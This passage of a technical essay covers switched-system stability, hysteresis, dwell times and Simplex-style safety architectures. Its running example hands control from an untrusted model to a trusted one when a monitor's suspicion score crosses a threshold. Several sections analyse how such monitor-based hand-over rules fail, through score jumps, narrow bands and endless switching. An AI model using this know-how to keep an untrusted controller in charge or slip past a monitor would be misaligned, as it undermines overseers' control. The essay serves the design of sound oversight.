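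The switches then use up part of the remaining decay. If ρ is the share of time in the unstable mode, the average stay must be longer than ln μ / (λs(1 − ρ) − λuρ), in the version that Kundu and Chatterjee present. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, write the same requirement as a single sum, in which time in the unstable mode and frequent switching draw on one allowance:

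(1 + λu/λs)ρ + ln μ / (λsτ) < 1

In the billing example, suppose the measure grows by 2% per step under the untrusted model and shrinks by 5% per step under the trusted one, with a jump factor of 4. The untrusted model could then have at most 72% of the steps, even if switching cost nothing. The required average stay rises steeply as its share increases:

| Untrusted model's share of steps | Average stay needed |
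|---|---|
| 25% | about 41 steps |
| 50% | about 88 steps |
| 72% or more | no stay is long enough |

With a 50% share, a job of 300 steps would have room for only about three switches, plus any allowance for bursts.

The condition limits the unstable time in every interval to a fixed allowance plus a share ρ of the interval's length. If the share were limited only over the whole job, the untrusted model could still stay in charge for one very long stretch at the start. Limiting it in every interval effectively sets a maximum stay for the untrusted model, alongside the limit on how often control can switch.

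*Stability of bimodal planar switched linear systems* (Tripathi and Agarwal, 2022) gives the time a stable mode must run after an unstable stint of a given length, for systems with two state variables, one stable mode and one unstable mode. The designer doesn't have to fix either time in advance, because a longer stable stint can make up for a longer unstable one. With the billing figures, the system would need about 70 trusted steps after an untrusted stint of 40, with 54 to make up for the two switches and 16 for the drift.

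The share-of-time condition is not necessary either. The last section's alternating pair of unstable controllers was stable even though it spent no time in a stable mode. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) checks, pair by pair, whether each stable mode can control each unstable one. One of its examples is stable despite spending more time in unstable modes than in stable ones. But this kind of guarantee requires detailed knowledge of how the unstable controller fails, while the share-of-time condition requires only a limit on how fast that controller makes things worse.

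### The effect of adaptation and delay

A controller that adjusts its own settings while running may need a longer stay. Its Lyapunov function can depend on those settings as well as on the state, so the function may rise just because the settings have changed. Eslami and Yu subtract the fastest possible rate of this rise, a, from the decay rate λ, so the average dwell time must be longer than ln μ / (λ − a). They also subtract a delay term proportional to the total time taken by sensing, reasoning, calling tools and deciding whether to switch. An earlier paper, Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, derived a condition linking the longest delays to the minimum average dwell time.

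In Eslami and Yu's full theorem, adaptation, delay and switching all subtract from the same decay rate. The theorem guarantees stability if the remainder, called the "stability budget", is positive. Their main simulations have a decay rate of 0.609 per second and a jump factor of 2.2.

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Average dwell time | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Decay rate | 0.609 | 0.609 |
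| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining budget | +0.217 | −4.662 |

Without adaptation or delay, the formula gives a minimum average stay of 1.30 seconds. Adaptation and delay in the stable run raise this to about 1.90 seconds, less than half of the 4.0 seconds used. A delay of more than about 0.24 seconds would cancel the entire decay rate, and the theorem could then not guarantee stability however slowly control switched.

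Eslami and Yu compared the predicted 1.30 seconds with the boundary between stable and unstable simulations, but they give that boundary as about 1.2 seconds in the text and about 1.35 in a figure caption. The lower value would fit a sufficient condition that is slightly too cautious. If the higher value is right, some stays that count as safe under the formula are unstable, so at least one of the estimated constants must be wrong.

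Another reason to doubt the decay rate is that Eslami and Yu took it from the slower mode's matrix alone, although the simulated system also contains a delayed term. At zero delay, that term becomes part of the mode's ordinary dynamics and lowers the decay rate from 0.609 to about 0.10 per second. The close match with 1.30 seconds may therefore be a coincidence. The budgets rely on the same rate, so +0.217 is not a proven safety margin, although that run did converge.

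Eslami and Yu call the sign of the budget a "reliable leading indicator of instability", but two runs with very different settings are weak evidence for this. They calculated the budget from the chosen settings, so it was negative from the start of the unstable run and did not detect anything during it. In that run, either adaptation or switching alone would have made the budget negative. The condition is only sufficient for stability, so a system with a negative budget may still be stable.

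## What does hysteresis prevent, and what does it not?

Hysteresis limits switching with two score thresholds, whereas a minimum stay limits it by time. Control passes one way at one threshold and returns only at the other. A household thermostat set to 20°C uses hysteresis if it turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. With a single threshold at 20°C, the heating would turn on and off whenever the temperature wavered around that value. Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, describe the extreme case of repeated switching, called Zeno behaviour, in which a system switches infinitely many times in a finite period.

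The gap between the thresholds keeps the thermostat from chattering because a room takes time to cross it. If the room warms by at most 0.1°C a minute and cools by at most 0.05°C, the heating stays on for at least 20 minutes and off for at least 40.

### The minimum stay from a pair of thresholds

Eslami and Yu prove a general version of this. Under their rule, one mode takes over when a score reaches +h and the other when it falls to −h. The current mode keeps control while the score is between the two thresholds. The score never changes faster than M per unit of time.

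When the first mode takes over, the score is at least +h. The second mode can't take over until the score falls to −h or lower, a change of at least 2h. If the score changes at a rate of at most M, this takes at least 2h/M. The same argument applies in the other direction, so each mode stays active for at least 2h/M.

The thresholds need not be centred on zero, because only the gap between them matters. Suppose the billing job hands over above 0.6 and hands back below 0.4, and the suspicion score changes by at most 0.02 per step. Each stay with either model then lasts at least 10 steps. In the last section's example, with a jump factor of 4 and a decay of 5% per step, stays needed to last 28 steps. Guaranteeing that through hysteresis alone would require a gap of 0.56, which would lower the hand-back threshold to 0.04. The trusted model might then keep control for most of the job.

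Eslami and Yu combine their bound with the dwell-time condition. If 2h/M is greater than ln μ / (λ − a), where a is the reduction due to adaptation, the hysteresis band alone keeps switching slow enough for stability. The band's width can vary between states, but the guarantee uses the smallest width.

The proof also assumes that the state stays within a bounded region. In a linear system, the state moves faster the further it is from the target, so without this assumption there might be no maximum speed M. But a system that switching has made unstable would leave any bounded region, so an engineer has to rule out runaway growth by other means before using the bound. In their main simulations, Eslami and Yu imposed the minimum stay directly, so those simulations do not test the bound.

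### Scores that jump

The proof fails if the score can jump. In the billing job, the untrusted model's script scored 0.72 at step 41 and the trusted model's replacement scored 0.25. The score fell from above 0.6 to below 0.4 as soon as control switched, so the pair of thresholds would have returned control as quickly as the single threshold did.

If the score jumps by J towards the other threshold at each switch and changes smoothly afterwards, the guaranteed stay shrinks to (2h − J)/M, because only 2h − J of the gap remains. There is no guarantee if J is at least as large as the gap. In the example, J is 0.47 and the gap is 0.2, so no stay is guaranteed. Lowering the hand-back threshold to 0.2 would keep the trusted model in charge at step 41, but perhaps only until its next action. If that action were reading a file and the monitor scored it at 0.05, control would return to the untrusted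 model with the permissions work unfinished.

Eslami and Yu's result does not cover such a score. Their score depends on the state, the controller's settings and memory, the output of its tools, and outside inputs, all of which change smoothly in the proof, but it does not depend directly on which mode is active. They also concede that the assumptions behind their stability theorems may be hard to verify for decision processes that involve large language models.

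### A band that is too narrow

A system can keep switching forever even when its score measures the state exactly. The matrices A0 and A1 from the second section are an example, where A0 is the fallback and takes over when the norm reaches 1. If A0 kept control until the norm fell to some lower level, the outcome from the same starting state, (0.1, 1), would depend on that level.

| Norm at which A0 hands back | Result from (0.1, 1) |
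|---|---|
| Below 1 (single threshold) | Switching never ends |
| 0.9 | Switching never ends |
| 0.7 | A0 takes over four times, then A1 keeps control |
| 0.6 | A0 takes over once |
| 0.47 | A0 takes over once |

A hand-back level of 0.9 makes no difference for the first six rounds, because A0's last step in each already takes the norm from above 1 to below 0.9. In later rounds, A0 sometimes runs for an extra step, but the norm is still at least about 0.53 when it hands back control. A1's first step then raises the norm above 1, and A0 takes over again.

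A1 can enlarge a state's norm by a factor of at most 2.118 in one step, 2.03 over two steps and 1.51 over three, and after five steps the norm is always smaller than it was at the start. Since 2.118 is the largest factor, if A0 hands back control at a norm of 1/2.118 (about 0.472) or lower, A1 can never bring the norm back to 1. With that handback level, A0 takes over at most once from any starting state.

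This costs very little in the example. A0 runs for six steps instead of five and is never needed again.

The band must therefore be wider than the overshoot of the controller that resumes control. For A1, the hand-over level must be more than 2.118 times the hand-back level. In *Robust output stabilization*, Efimov, Panteley and Loría (2009) build the same rule into a supervisor that chooses controllers by the size of the error. Each controller has its own range of errors, and a controller for smaller errors can take over only when the error is low enough that its worst overshoot would stay within its range. They prove that, without outside disturbances, the supervisor switches only a finite number of times and the error goes to zero. With disturbances, the error stays bounded, but switching may continue.

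The proof requires each controller to be stable within its range. An unstable controller has no maximum overshoot, so no hand-back level is low enough to prevent another hand-over. If the untrusted controller enlarged the error by 2% per step, handing control back to it at an error of 0.472 would lead to another hand-over after 38 steps, and handing it back at 0.1 would lead to one after 117. A wider band would therefore keep the untrusted controller in control for longer each time, but would not stop the switching.

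### Comparing controllers by ratio

A fixed gap is hard to choose if the scale of the score changes. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, use a ratio instead. Their supervisor chooses among controllers designed for different guesses about how a machine behaves. For each guess, it keeps a monitoring signal, which is a sum of squared prediction errors in which older errors count less. A low signal means the guess's recent predictions have been accurate.

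Under the scale-independent hysteresis rule of Hespanha and colleagues, the supervisor switches to the controller with the smallest signal when the active controller's signal reaches 1 + h times that value. Suppose h is 0.5, the active controller's signal is 3.0 and the best rival's is 2.1. The ratio is 1.43, below the threshold of 1.5, so the supervisor keeps the active controller. If the machine became noisier and both signals doubled, the ratio would be the same and the supervisor still wouldn't switch. A rule that switched at a fixed gap of 1.0 would keep the active controller before the doubling but replace it afterwards.

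Scale independence also helps to limit the number of switches. Multiplying every signal by the same growing factor cancels the fading of old errors and turns the signals into running totals that only rise. The supervisor would make the same choices from these totals:

1. When a controller takes over, its total is the smallest.
2. When it loses control, its total is 1 + h times that of the controller replacing it.
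3. The replacement's total has not fallen in the meantime, so the outgoing controller's total has grown by a factor of at least 1 + h.

A controller's total must therefore grow by a factor of 1 + h between when it takes control and when it loses it. With m controllers, the number of switches over any period is at most 1 + m + m ln R / ln(1 + h), where R is any one controller's total at the end of the period divided by the smallest total at the start. With two controllers, h = 0.5 and R = 100, the limit is 25 switches. Raising h to 1 reduces it to 16.

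If one guess is exactly right and there is no noise, its error total stops growing, so switching eventually stops. With constant noise, switching may continue, with an average dwell time of ln(1 + h) / (fm), where f is the rate at which old errors fade and m is the number of controllers. For two controllers and a fading rate of 2% per second, the average is about 10 seconds with h = 0.5 and 27 seconds with h = 2. Halving the fading rate would double both figures, but the supervisor would also take longer to detect a real change in the machine.

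Comparing signals by their ratio works poorly near zero, because two tiny signals can differ by a large factor. When there is noise, Hespanha and colleagues add a small positive constant to every signal so that trivial differences don't cause a switch. As a result, the error may settle near zero instead of reaching it.

This supervisor also avoids the jump in the billing example. It updates the signals for all its guesses whichever controller is active, so a switch does not change any signal by itself. The billing monitor scores only the active model. After a hand-over, it has no current score for the untrusted model, and a low score for the trusted model is weak evidence of what would happen after a hand-back.

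### Hysteresis compared with a minimum stay

Hespanha and colleagues prefer hysteresis to a fixed minimum time on each controller because a hysteresis rule can replace a failing controller as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

Another advantage of hysteresis, according to Efimov and colleagues, is that each controller needs to work only within its own range. With a minimum stay, the error could leave that range before the supervisor was allowed to switch. In one of their examples, the controllers make one chaotic system follow another. A low-energy controller handles errors between 0.1 and 1, where it is reliable, and a more forceful one handles errors between 1 and 5. Outside those ranges, the supervisor applies no control. In simulations, the supervised combination followed most closely in the final part of the run while using the least control energy. It did worse over the whole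 run when the initial error was large.

However, hysteresis can allow rapid switching. Efimov and colleagues could guarantee faster convergence with a minimum stay. Hysteresis is also less reliable if the supervisor sees only part of the state, because the part it measures might stay between the thresholds while the rest grows without limit. In the billing job, for example, a suspicion score might stay moderate while half-finished edits pile up.

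Hysteresis and a minimum stay can also be used together. Efimov and colleagues' supervisor combines them, so its minimum stay can be very short (0.01 seconds in one example). If the hysteresis zone already allows for overshoot, the minimum stay doesn't have to be long enough to ensure stability by itself.

Lu and Mo use a threshold to trigger hand-overs and a timer to trigger hand-backs. At step k, the fallback takes over if the norm reaches log k, and it stays in control for about log k steps. With natural logarithms, the threshold at step 1,000 is 6.9 and the fallback stays for 7 steps. At step 1,000,000, the threshold is 13.8 and the fallback stays for 14 steps. Unnecessary hand-overs become rarer as the threshold rises.

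*Almost Surely √T Regret for Adaptive LQR* (2023) also sets a minimum stay only for the fallback, and proves the fallback takes over only a finite number of times. In both designs, the learned controller improves as it collects data, until it no longer needs the fallback. Operators can't assume an untrusted model will improve this way.

### Route flap damping on the internet

Internet routers have used paired thresholds on a large scale, with mixed results. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. A faulty link can make a route "flap", or repeatedly disappear and return, and each change makes routers across the internet recalculate their paths. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), an internet standard also known as RFC 2439, describes a way to suppress unstable routes. It was meant to reduce the load on routers and prevent sustained oscillations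 without slowing down routes that are generally stable.

A router gives each route from each neighbour a penalty, which rises with every change and decays over time. With the default settings for Cisco routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a change in the route's details adds 500, and the penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the penalty exceeds 2,000 points and resumes once it falls below 750. Decay from 2,000 to 750 takes about 21 minutes. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which three flaps two minutes apart lead to more than 28 minutes of suppression.

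Mao and colleagues found that damping could also suppress a route after a single failure. When a network withdraws its route to an unreachable destination, its neighbours switch to longer paths through one another and announce them before detecting that these have failed too. A router further away counts each announcement as another flap.

In one worked example, five networks are all connected to one another, and one withdraws a route once. A router attached to the group receives three announcements of dead paths followed by a withdrawal. On Cisco's scale, these four messages add nearly 2,500 penalty points, enough to suppress the route for at least 15 minutes. If the original link recovers in the meantime, the router ignores the working route, even though the router may have no other.

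In simulations with larger groups, recovery took up to an hour with damping and less than 30 seconds without it. The penalty measured the network's reaction to a failure as well as the instability of the link. A suspicion score may similarly rise because of the confusion after a switch. Mao and colleagues modified the penalty to ignore runs of steadily worsening routes, which are typical of the search after a failure. This removed the problem in every network layout they studied.

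Pei, Massey and Zhang also found that damping worked as intended only when a route kept flapping. After a small number of flaps, it delayed recovery.

Raising the upper threshold reduces the harm but also the benefit. RIPE, a forum for network operators, published measurements of this trade-off.

| Suppression threshold | Prefixes suppressed at some point | Reduction in churn |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% |
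| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11.26% |
| 18,000 | 0.32% | 8.12% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared 85% of the prefixes that would have been suppressed and kept about 40% of the reduction in churn. A small number of very unstable prefixes caused much of the churn, and the higher threshold could still suppress them. RIPE suggested that manufacturers could raise the default to 6,000, but warned that this could surprise operators who relied on the existing default.

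By 2011, most operators had turned damping off because it penalised well-connected sites. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, 2014) listed the same Cisco defaults that Mao and colleagues had reported twelve years earlier. Juniper, another manufacturer, still used a threshold of 3,000, and there was no consensus on which values to use.

### Handover between mobile-phone masts

A mobile phone has to change masts as its user moves. Around the midpoint between two masts, their signals are about equally strong, and reflections and obstacles make both fluctuate. A phone that always used the stronger signal could therefore switch back and forth many times, which engineers call ping-pong. Each switch requires signalling between the phone and the network and can briefly interrupt the connection.

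Networks reduce ping-pong with a margin and a waiting time. The new mast's signal must be stronger than the old one's by a set number of decibels, and must stay that way for a set period before the phone reports it. The 4G standard allows a hysteresis setting of 0 to 15 decibels, in half-decibel steps, and a waiting time of 0 to 5.12 seconds. The waiting time filters out brief jumps in the signal that would cross any reasonable margin. It comes before the handover, unlike a minimum stay, which delays the next switch afterwards.

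But if the network waits too long, the old mast's signal may become too weak to use. That mast sends the command to switch, so the phone may never receive it and the connection can drop. A larger margin or longer wait therefore reduces ping-pong but makes late handovers more likely.

Suppose two masts stand 1 km apart and their signals weaken by 35 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance, without fluctuating. A margin of 3 decibels delays the handover until the phone is about 49 metres past the midpoint, and a margin of 6 decibels increases that to about 97 metres.

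The effect of the waiting time depends on the phone's speed. During a wait of 0.64 seconds, someone walking moves about a metre, but a passenger on a 300 km/h train moves 53 metres. With a 3-decibel margin, the new mast's signal would be about 6.3 decibels stronger than the old one's by the end of the train passenger's wait. The same settings could therefore suit the walker but cause the passenger's call to drop.

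## How do engineers hand control to a trusted backup and back?

Engineers who pair an unproven controller with a trusted backup time the hand-over so that the backup can still correct the problem. A late hand-over in a phone network drops a call, but in a self-driving car it may leave the backup with no way to avoid a crash.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which engineers introduced in the 1990s to make it safer to upgrade the control software of a running machine. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts:

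- The advanced controller does the normal work. It performs well but is too complex to verify.
- The baseline controller is a simple backup. Engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe from a certain set of starting states, called the recoverable region.
- The decision module checks each action the advanced controller proposes. If the action would take the machine out of the recoverable region, the backup takes over instead.

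The check has to look ahead because a moving machine can be safe now but already unable to stop in time. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region as a set of safe states that the backup never takes the machine out of. The advanced controller may act only if the machine will still be in the region one step later. So a machine that starts in the region stays there, whichever controller acts at each step.

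This holds for every possible pattern of switching, so the recoverable region guarantees safety much as a common Lyapunov function guarantees stability. But it doesn't guarantee progress, and a machine could switch between controllers inside its region forever without finishing its job.

Finding the region is difficult for a complicated machine. The usual methods approximate the states that the backup could reach, and their cautious errors build up. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that this makes the calculated region smaller than the real one and causes needless hand-overs. Their design enlarges the region while the machine runs. After each hand-over, it checks whether the backup could have kept the machine safe if the blocked action had gone ahead. If so, it adds the resulting state to the region, along with the states the backup would have passed through. If not, it searches for a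 "patch", a short series of commands that leads back into the region. The advanced controller can then take the same action next time without a hand-over.

### A braking example

Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated rover that drives to a target among fixed obstacles. A neural network steers the rover. When the backup takes over, it first brakes as hard as possible. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and can slow down by 1.6 metres per second every second.

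The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At top speed, this is 0.64 / 3.2 = 0.20 m. The rover must also stop at least 0.20 m from any obstacle, and it needs another 0.01 m because an obstacle could stick out between two of its sensors. The edge of the recoverable region at top speed is therefore 0.41 m from the nearest obstacle. At half that speed, the braking distance is 0.05 m and the edge is at 0.26 m.

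Suppose the rover is 0.55 m from an obstacle and heading straight for it at top speed. The decision module checks every tenth of a second, and the rover moves 0.08 m between checks.

1. The next step would leave the rover 0.47 m away. This is still inside the region, so the neural network keeps control.
2. The step after that would leave it 0.39 m away, which is outside. The decision module blocks the action, and the backup brakes from 0.47 m.
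3. Half a second later, the rover stops 0.27 m from the obstacle.

If the decision module returned control as soon as the neural network's next action was recoverable, the rover would start to chatter. After two braking steps, it would be moving at 0.48 m/s, 0.34 m from the obstacle. If the neural network's next action was to hold that speed, the network would get control back, move the rover about 5 cm and lose control again at the next step.

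Phan and colleagues avoid this with a stricter condition for hand-back, which requires the rover to be at least 0.81 m from every obstacle. The extra 0.40 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed, so the neural network keeps control for at least half a second after each hand-back. This is Eslami and Yu's minimum stay for a pair of thresholds, and it holds here because the score is a physical distance, which can't jump when control switches.

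The wide margin means the neural network cannot resume while the rover is between two obstacles less than about 1.8 m apart. The rover cannot be at least 0.81 m from both obstacles there, so the backup has to drive it out of the gap first.

### Permanent hand-over

In the original Simplex designs, an advanced controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until a person turned it back on. This makes sense for a software upgrade, because the old version can run the machine while engineers look for the fault in the new one, and nobody has reason to expect the new version to do better on a second attempt. Like the default in Anthropic's apps, a permanent hand-over prevents chattering but leaves the backup to do the rest of the job.

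Phan and colleagues list two gaps that limited later designs. Engineers had no established rules for returning control and no way to correct an advanced controller after it made a mistake.

Engineers may not have designed the backup to finish the job. After braking, the rover's backup turns to a random safe heading and drives off, so if it kept control permanently, the rover would reach its target only by luck. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Its backup turns the pump off, which prevents an overdose, but the person can't go without insulin for long.

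If control can return, the backup can also be simpler, because it only has to keep the machine safe until the advanced controller resumes.

### Hand-back in Neural Simplex and SOTER

In Neural Simplex, control must never return to the untrusted controller in a state where the decision module would immediately take it away again. Any rule that meets this condition is equally safe, because the decision module still checks every action. The choice of rule affects only how often control switches and how much work gets done.

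The rover's rule requires a margin, while the artificial pancreas uses a simulation. Its decision module simulates the next ten steps with the neural network in charge and returns control to the network only if no hand-over to the backup would occur in that time. This rule can return control earlier when the network is about to do something harmless, but it depends on the simulation correctly predicting what the network will do.

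SOTER, a framework for programming robots that Desai, Ghosh and colleagues published in 2019, does not make this prediction. As Phan and colleagues describe it, control returns only if the machine would be safe for the next two steps whatever the controller did. They call this more conservative, but two steps is a short time. If "safe" means inside the recoverable region, a two-step rule would let the rover's neural network resume at 0.57 m even at top speed, much closer to the obstacle than 0.81 m. So a rule can assume the worst about the advanced controller and still allow frequent switching.

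Neural Simplex also retrains the neural network while the backup is in charge. The network keeps proposing actions that the machine doesn't carry out, and the training penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. The backup took over in only 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs from random starting points, but it was in control for 70,974 steps in total. That is about 156 steps per affected run, which is longer than the neural network's average run of about 140 steps.

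Phan and colleagues then ran the neural network on its own from 1,000 new starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, the figures were 8 and 970. For the artificial pancreas, they deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

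These results show that retraining worked, but they provide little evidence about hand-back itself because the tests did not compare it with a permanent hand-over. Phan and colleagues report that the exact margin and look-ahead time made little difference. In the pancreas test, the retrained network triggered no hand-overs, so the hand-back rule was not used.

### Planning the hand-back

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) compares one-way and two-way switching in CARLA, a driving simulator. The advanced controller was a learned driving system, and the backup was the simulator's own autopilot.

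In the dynamic simplex strategy, a hand-over to the backup has to be fast, so a small neural network estimates each controller's speed and risk of collision and picks the better one for the moment. The backup can keep driving while the system decides whether to hand control back, so the system first simulates several hundred possible futures, with changes in weather, traffic and camera faults. It applies a penalty for repeated switching only to hand-backs, so that the penalty never delays a hand-over.

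The car must not hand control back to the learned system at junctions, in roundabouts or during lane changes. Before taking over, the incoming controller runs in the background to catch up with the current situation. The car may also have to slow down before handing control to the autopilot, because the learned system drives faster than the autopilot can handle.

Luo and colleagues ran each design 30 times on each of four routes. One alternative switched only once, to the backup. Another could switch both ways but considered only the next step. The table gives median travel times without camera faults, with the average number of hand-backs per run in brackets.

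| Route | One-way switching | Two-way, next step only | Dynamic simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 251 s | 129 s (4.5) | 152 s (2.4) |
| Suburb | never finished | 108 s (1.5) | 111 s (0.7) |
| Motorway | 565 s | 427 s (4.7) | 362 s (3.0) |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s | 117 s (2.4) | 106 s (1.5) |

On the three routes that one-way switching could finish, it took about 38% to 65% longer than dynamic simplex. On the suburban route, one-way switching and the autopilot driving alone each failed all 30 runs. The learned system failed only once on that route, so permanently handing control to the autopilot was worse there than letting the learned system drive unsafely.

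The benefit of planning was clearest when a camera failed. With a permanent fault in the central camera, the next-step rule failed to finish 33 of 120 runs and dynamic simplex failed to finish 6. With intermittent faults, the numbers were 21 and 3. The timing of each hand-back seems to have mattered more than the number of hand-backs. On the suburban route with a permanent fault, dynamic simplex handed back more often than the next-step rule, 2.2 times per run against 1.4, but failed 6 times instead of 15.

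The penalty for switching needed tuning. Without a penalty, the car drove fastest but had more collisions or unfinished routes. With a heavy penalty and no reward for speed, it was much slower. More planning also reduced switching, but it could slow the car down. Simulating 2,000 futures instead of 500 reduced the average number of switches from 5.4 to 3.3 but increased the average journey time from 197 to 231 seconds.

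Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't be verified. The autopilot had no proven recoverable region, so the design follows the structure of Simplex but lacks its safety guarantee.

### Checking stored plans instead of the backup

The proof that a backup is safe from every state in a region can be the hardest part of Simplex. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, replace it with a check on one plan at a time. At each step:

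1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup adds a series of further commands, making a plan that should end in lasting safety. For a car, the plan might be to carry out the proposed command, pull over and stop.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the machine would stay safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
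4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan it accepted.

After the machine takes one step of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe, so it always has a checked plan to follow. This means the backup can make mistakes without causing an accident. Engineers only have to supply one safe plan in advance, for the starting state. Sheikhi and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

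Tests of the design used simulated F-16 aircraft that started in a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The backup was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. When the networks were used directly with three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With plan-checking and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft ended up flying in a pattern similar to a roundabout.

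In a similar test with ground robots, the system stayed safe but the robots made no progress. They started around a circle. The advanced controller steered them toward the opposite side, and the backup steered them out of the circle. With many robots, the decision module kept predicting that some pair would collide, so all the robots switched to the backup and moved outwards. Once they had spread out, the advanced controller took over again and drew them back in. Sheikhi and colleagues describe this endless repetition as "similar to a livelock", a state in which a system stays busy without making progress.

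The remedy was for the decision module to move one robot at a time to its backup plan until the combined plan was safe, while the others continued as before. The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their targets.

| Robots | All switch together | Robots switch individually |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

When 13 robots switched together, they finished an average of 32 units from their targets. If the circle had the same radius of 10 as in the earlier tests, they had started 20 units away, so on average they ended up farther from their targets than they began. In one of those earlier tests, 12 robots all reached their targets despite ten switches to stored plans, but the 8% success rate suggests that this run was lucky.

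This is the clearest measured case of switching that makes the outcome worse while every safety check works. The two controllers had opposite aims, like the two models that keep undoing each other's work in the billing job. The design did not require a margin or a minimum time on the backup before handing control back. Adding either would have slowed the cycle but probably not ended it, because the backup moved the robots away from their targets however long it ran.

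### Lu and Mo's growing fallback period

The Simplex designs keep a system within a fixed boundary. Lu and Mo instead limit the long-run average cost of a system that random disturbances keep pushing off target. Their controller learns how the system works while running it, and early mistakes can make the system unstable. The fallback is to stop controlling the system for a while, which works because the system settles by itself. For a system that doesn't, engineers could first add a simple controller known to stabilise it.

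After a short warm-up with random inputs, the algorithm does the following at each step k:

1. It estimates the system's dynamics from the data so far and calculates the controller that would be best if the estimates were correct.
2. If a fallback period is under way, the learned controller stays off and the algorithm counts down.
3. Otherwise, it compares two numbers with log k: the distance of the state from the target, and the controller's gain, which measures how strongly it reacts to errors. If either number is at least log k, a fallback period begins and lasts for log k steps, rounded down, plus one.
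4. If both are below log k, the learned controller acts.

The algorithm also adds a small random input at every step so that it can keep learning, and this input fades over time.

The check on the gain catches some bad controllers before they act. Because the threshold keeps rising, the fallback barely worsens long-run performance. The fallback period lengthens over time because the fallback may need many steps to undo temporary growth, as in Lu and Mo's two-matrix example. In their main test, disturbances eventually fade by about 4% per step without control. At step 1,000, the fallback lasts 7 steps and would remove about a quarter of a disturbance fading at that rate. At step 100 million, it lasts 19 steps and would remove just over half.

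Lu and Mo prove that combining the learned controller with the fallback keeps the average cost finite at every stage, even if the learned controller alone would be unstable. They also prove that the combination approaches the best possible controller with probability 1. The extra cost shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so running a hundred times as many steps reduces it to about a tenth. But the guarantee covers only averages, and a large disturbance can still push the state far from the target, so the algorithm could not by itself keep a rover 0.20 m from an obstacle.

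The main test used a simplified model of a chemical plant with eight state variables and four inputs. Lu and Mo ran the learned controller 20 times without the fallback, and both the estimates and the control performance diverged in 7 runs. With the fallback, all 20 runs converged and performed better than even the successful runs without it. Because this comparison removed the fallback entirely, it does not show whether the growing period was necessary or a fixed one would have worked as well.

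### Switching when the dynamics are unknown

Lu and Mo's system has one set of dynamics to learn, while *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) deals with several modes, each with its own unknown dynamics. Something outside the algorithm chooses the order of the modes and reveals only the next one, but the algorithm decides when to switch. The paper's example is a doctor who changes a patient's treatment but must give each drug time to work.

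The minimum stay has to shrink the squared size of the state to a chosen fraction α of what it was at the previous switch, apart from an allowance for noise. With known dynamics, a sufficient stay is

(ln ρ + ln χ − ln α) / −ln(1 − η)

or one step if that is longer. Here η is the fraction by which the current controller's Lyapunov function is sure to fall at each step, before noise. The other two terms, ρ and χ, measure how unevenly the current and next controllers' functions weigh different errors. They play the part of the jump factor. If both are 4, α is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the stay must be at least 33 steps.

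When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm estimates these quantities from data and adds a margin for uncertainty. It uses a learned controller in a mode only after collecting enough data there. Until then, it runs a fallback that engineers already know stabilises that mode, and uses the fallback's Lyapunov function to calculate how long to stay in the mode. The number of times it uses a fallback grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of switches.

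These results are theoretical, and the guarantee holds with high probability. Part of the performance loss, compared with an algorithm that knew the dynamics from the start, grows roughly with the number of switches to the power of three quarters, so 16 times as many switches would multiply that part by about 8. Another part grows in proportion to the number of what the paper calls "malignant" switches, which tend to make later switches more harmful.

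This method suits planned changes better than emergencies because it has to complete the minimum stay before switching, whereas a Simplex decision module can hand over at any step. It also needs a stabilising fallback for every mode, including any mode normally run by an untrusted controller.

### What the designs need

All these designs use a model to predict what the machine will do next. For the rover, a formula for braking distance is enough. The F-16 tests needed a flight model with 16 variables per aircraft, and the decision module had to run it faster than real time. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* learns its model from data, but assumes the dynamics are linear and its first estimate of them is already close to correct.

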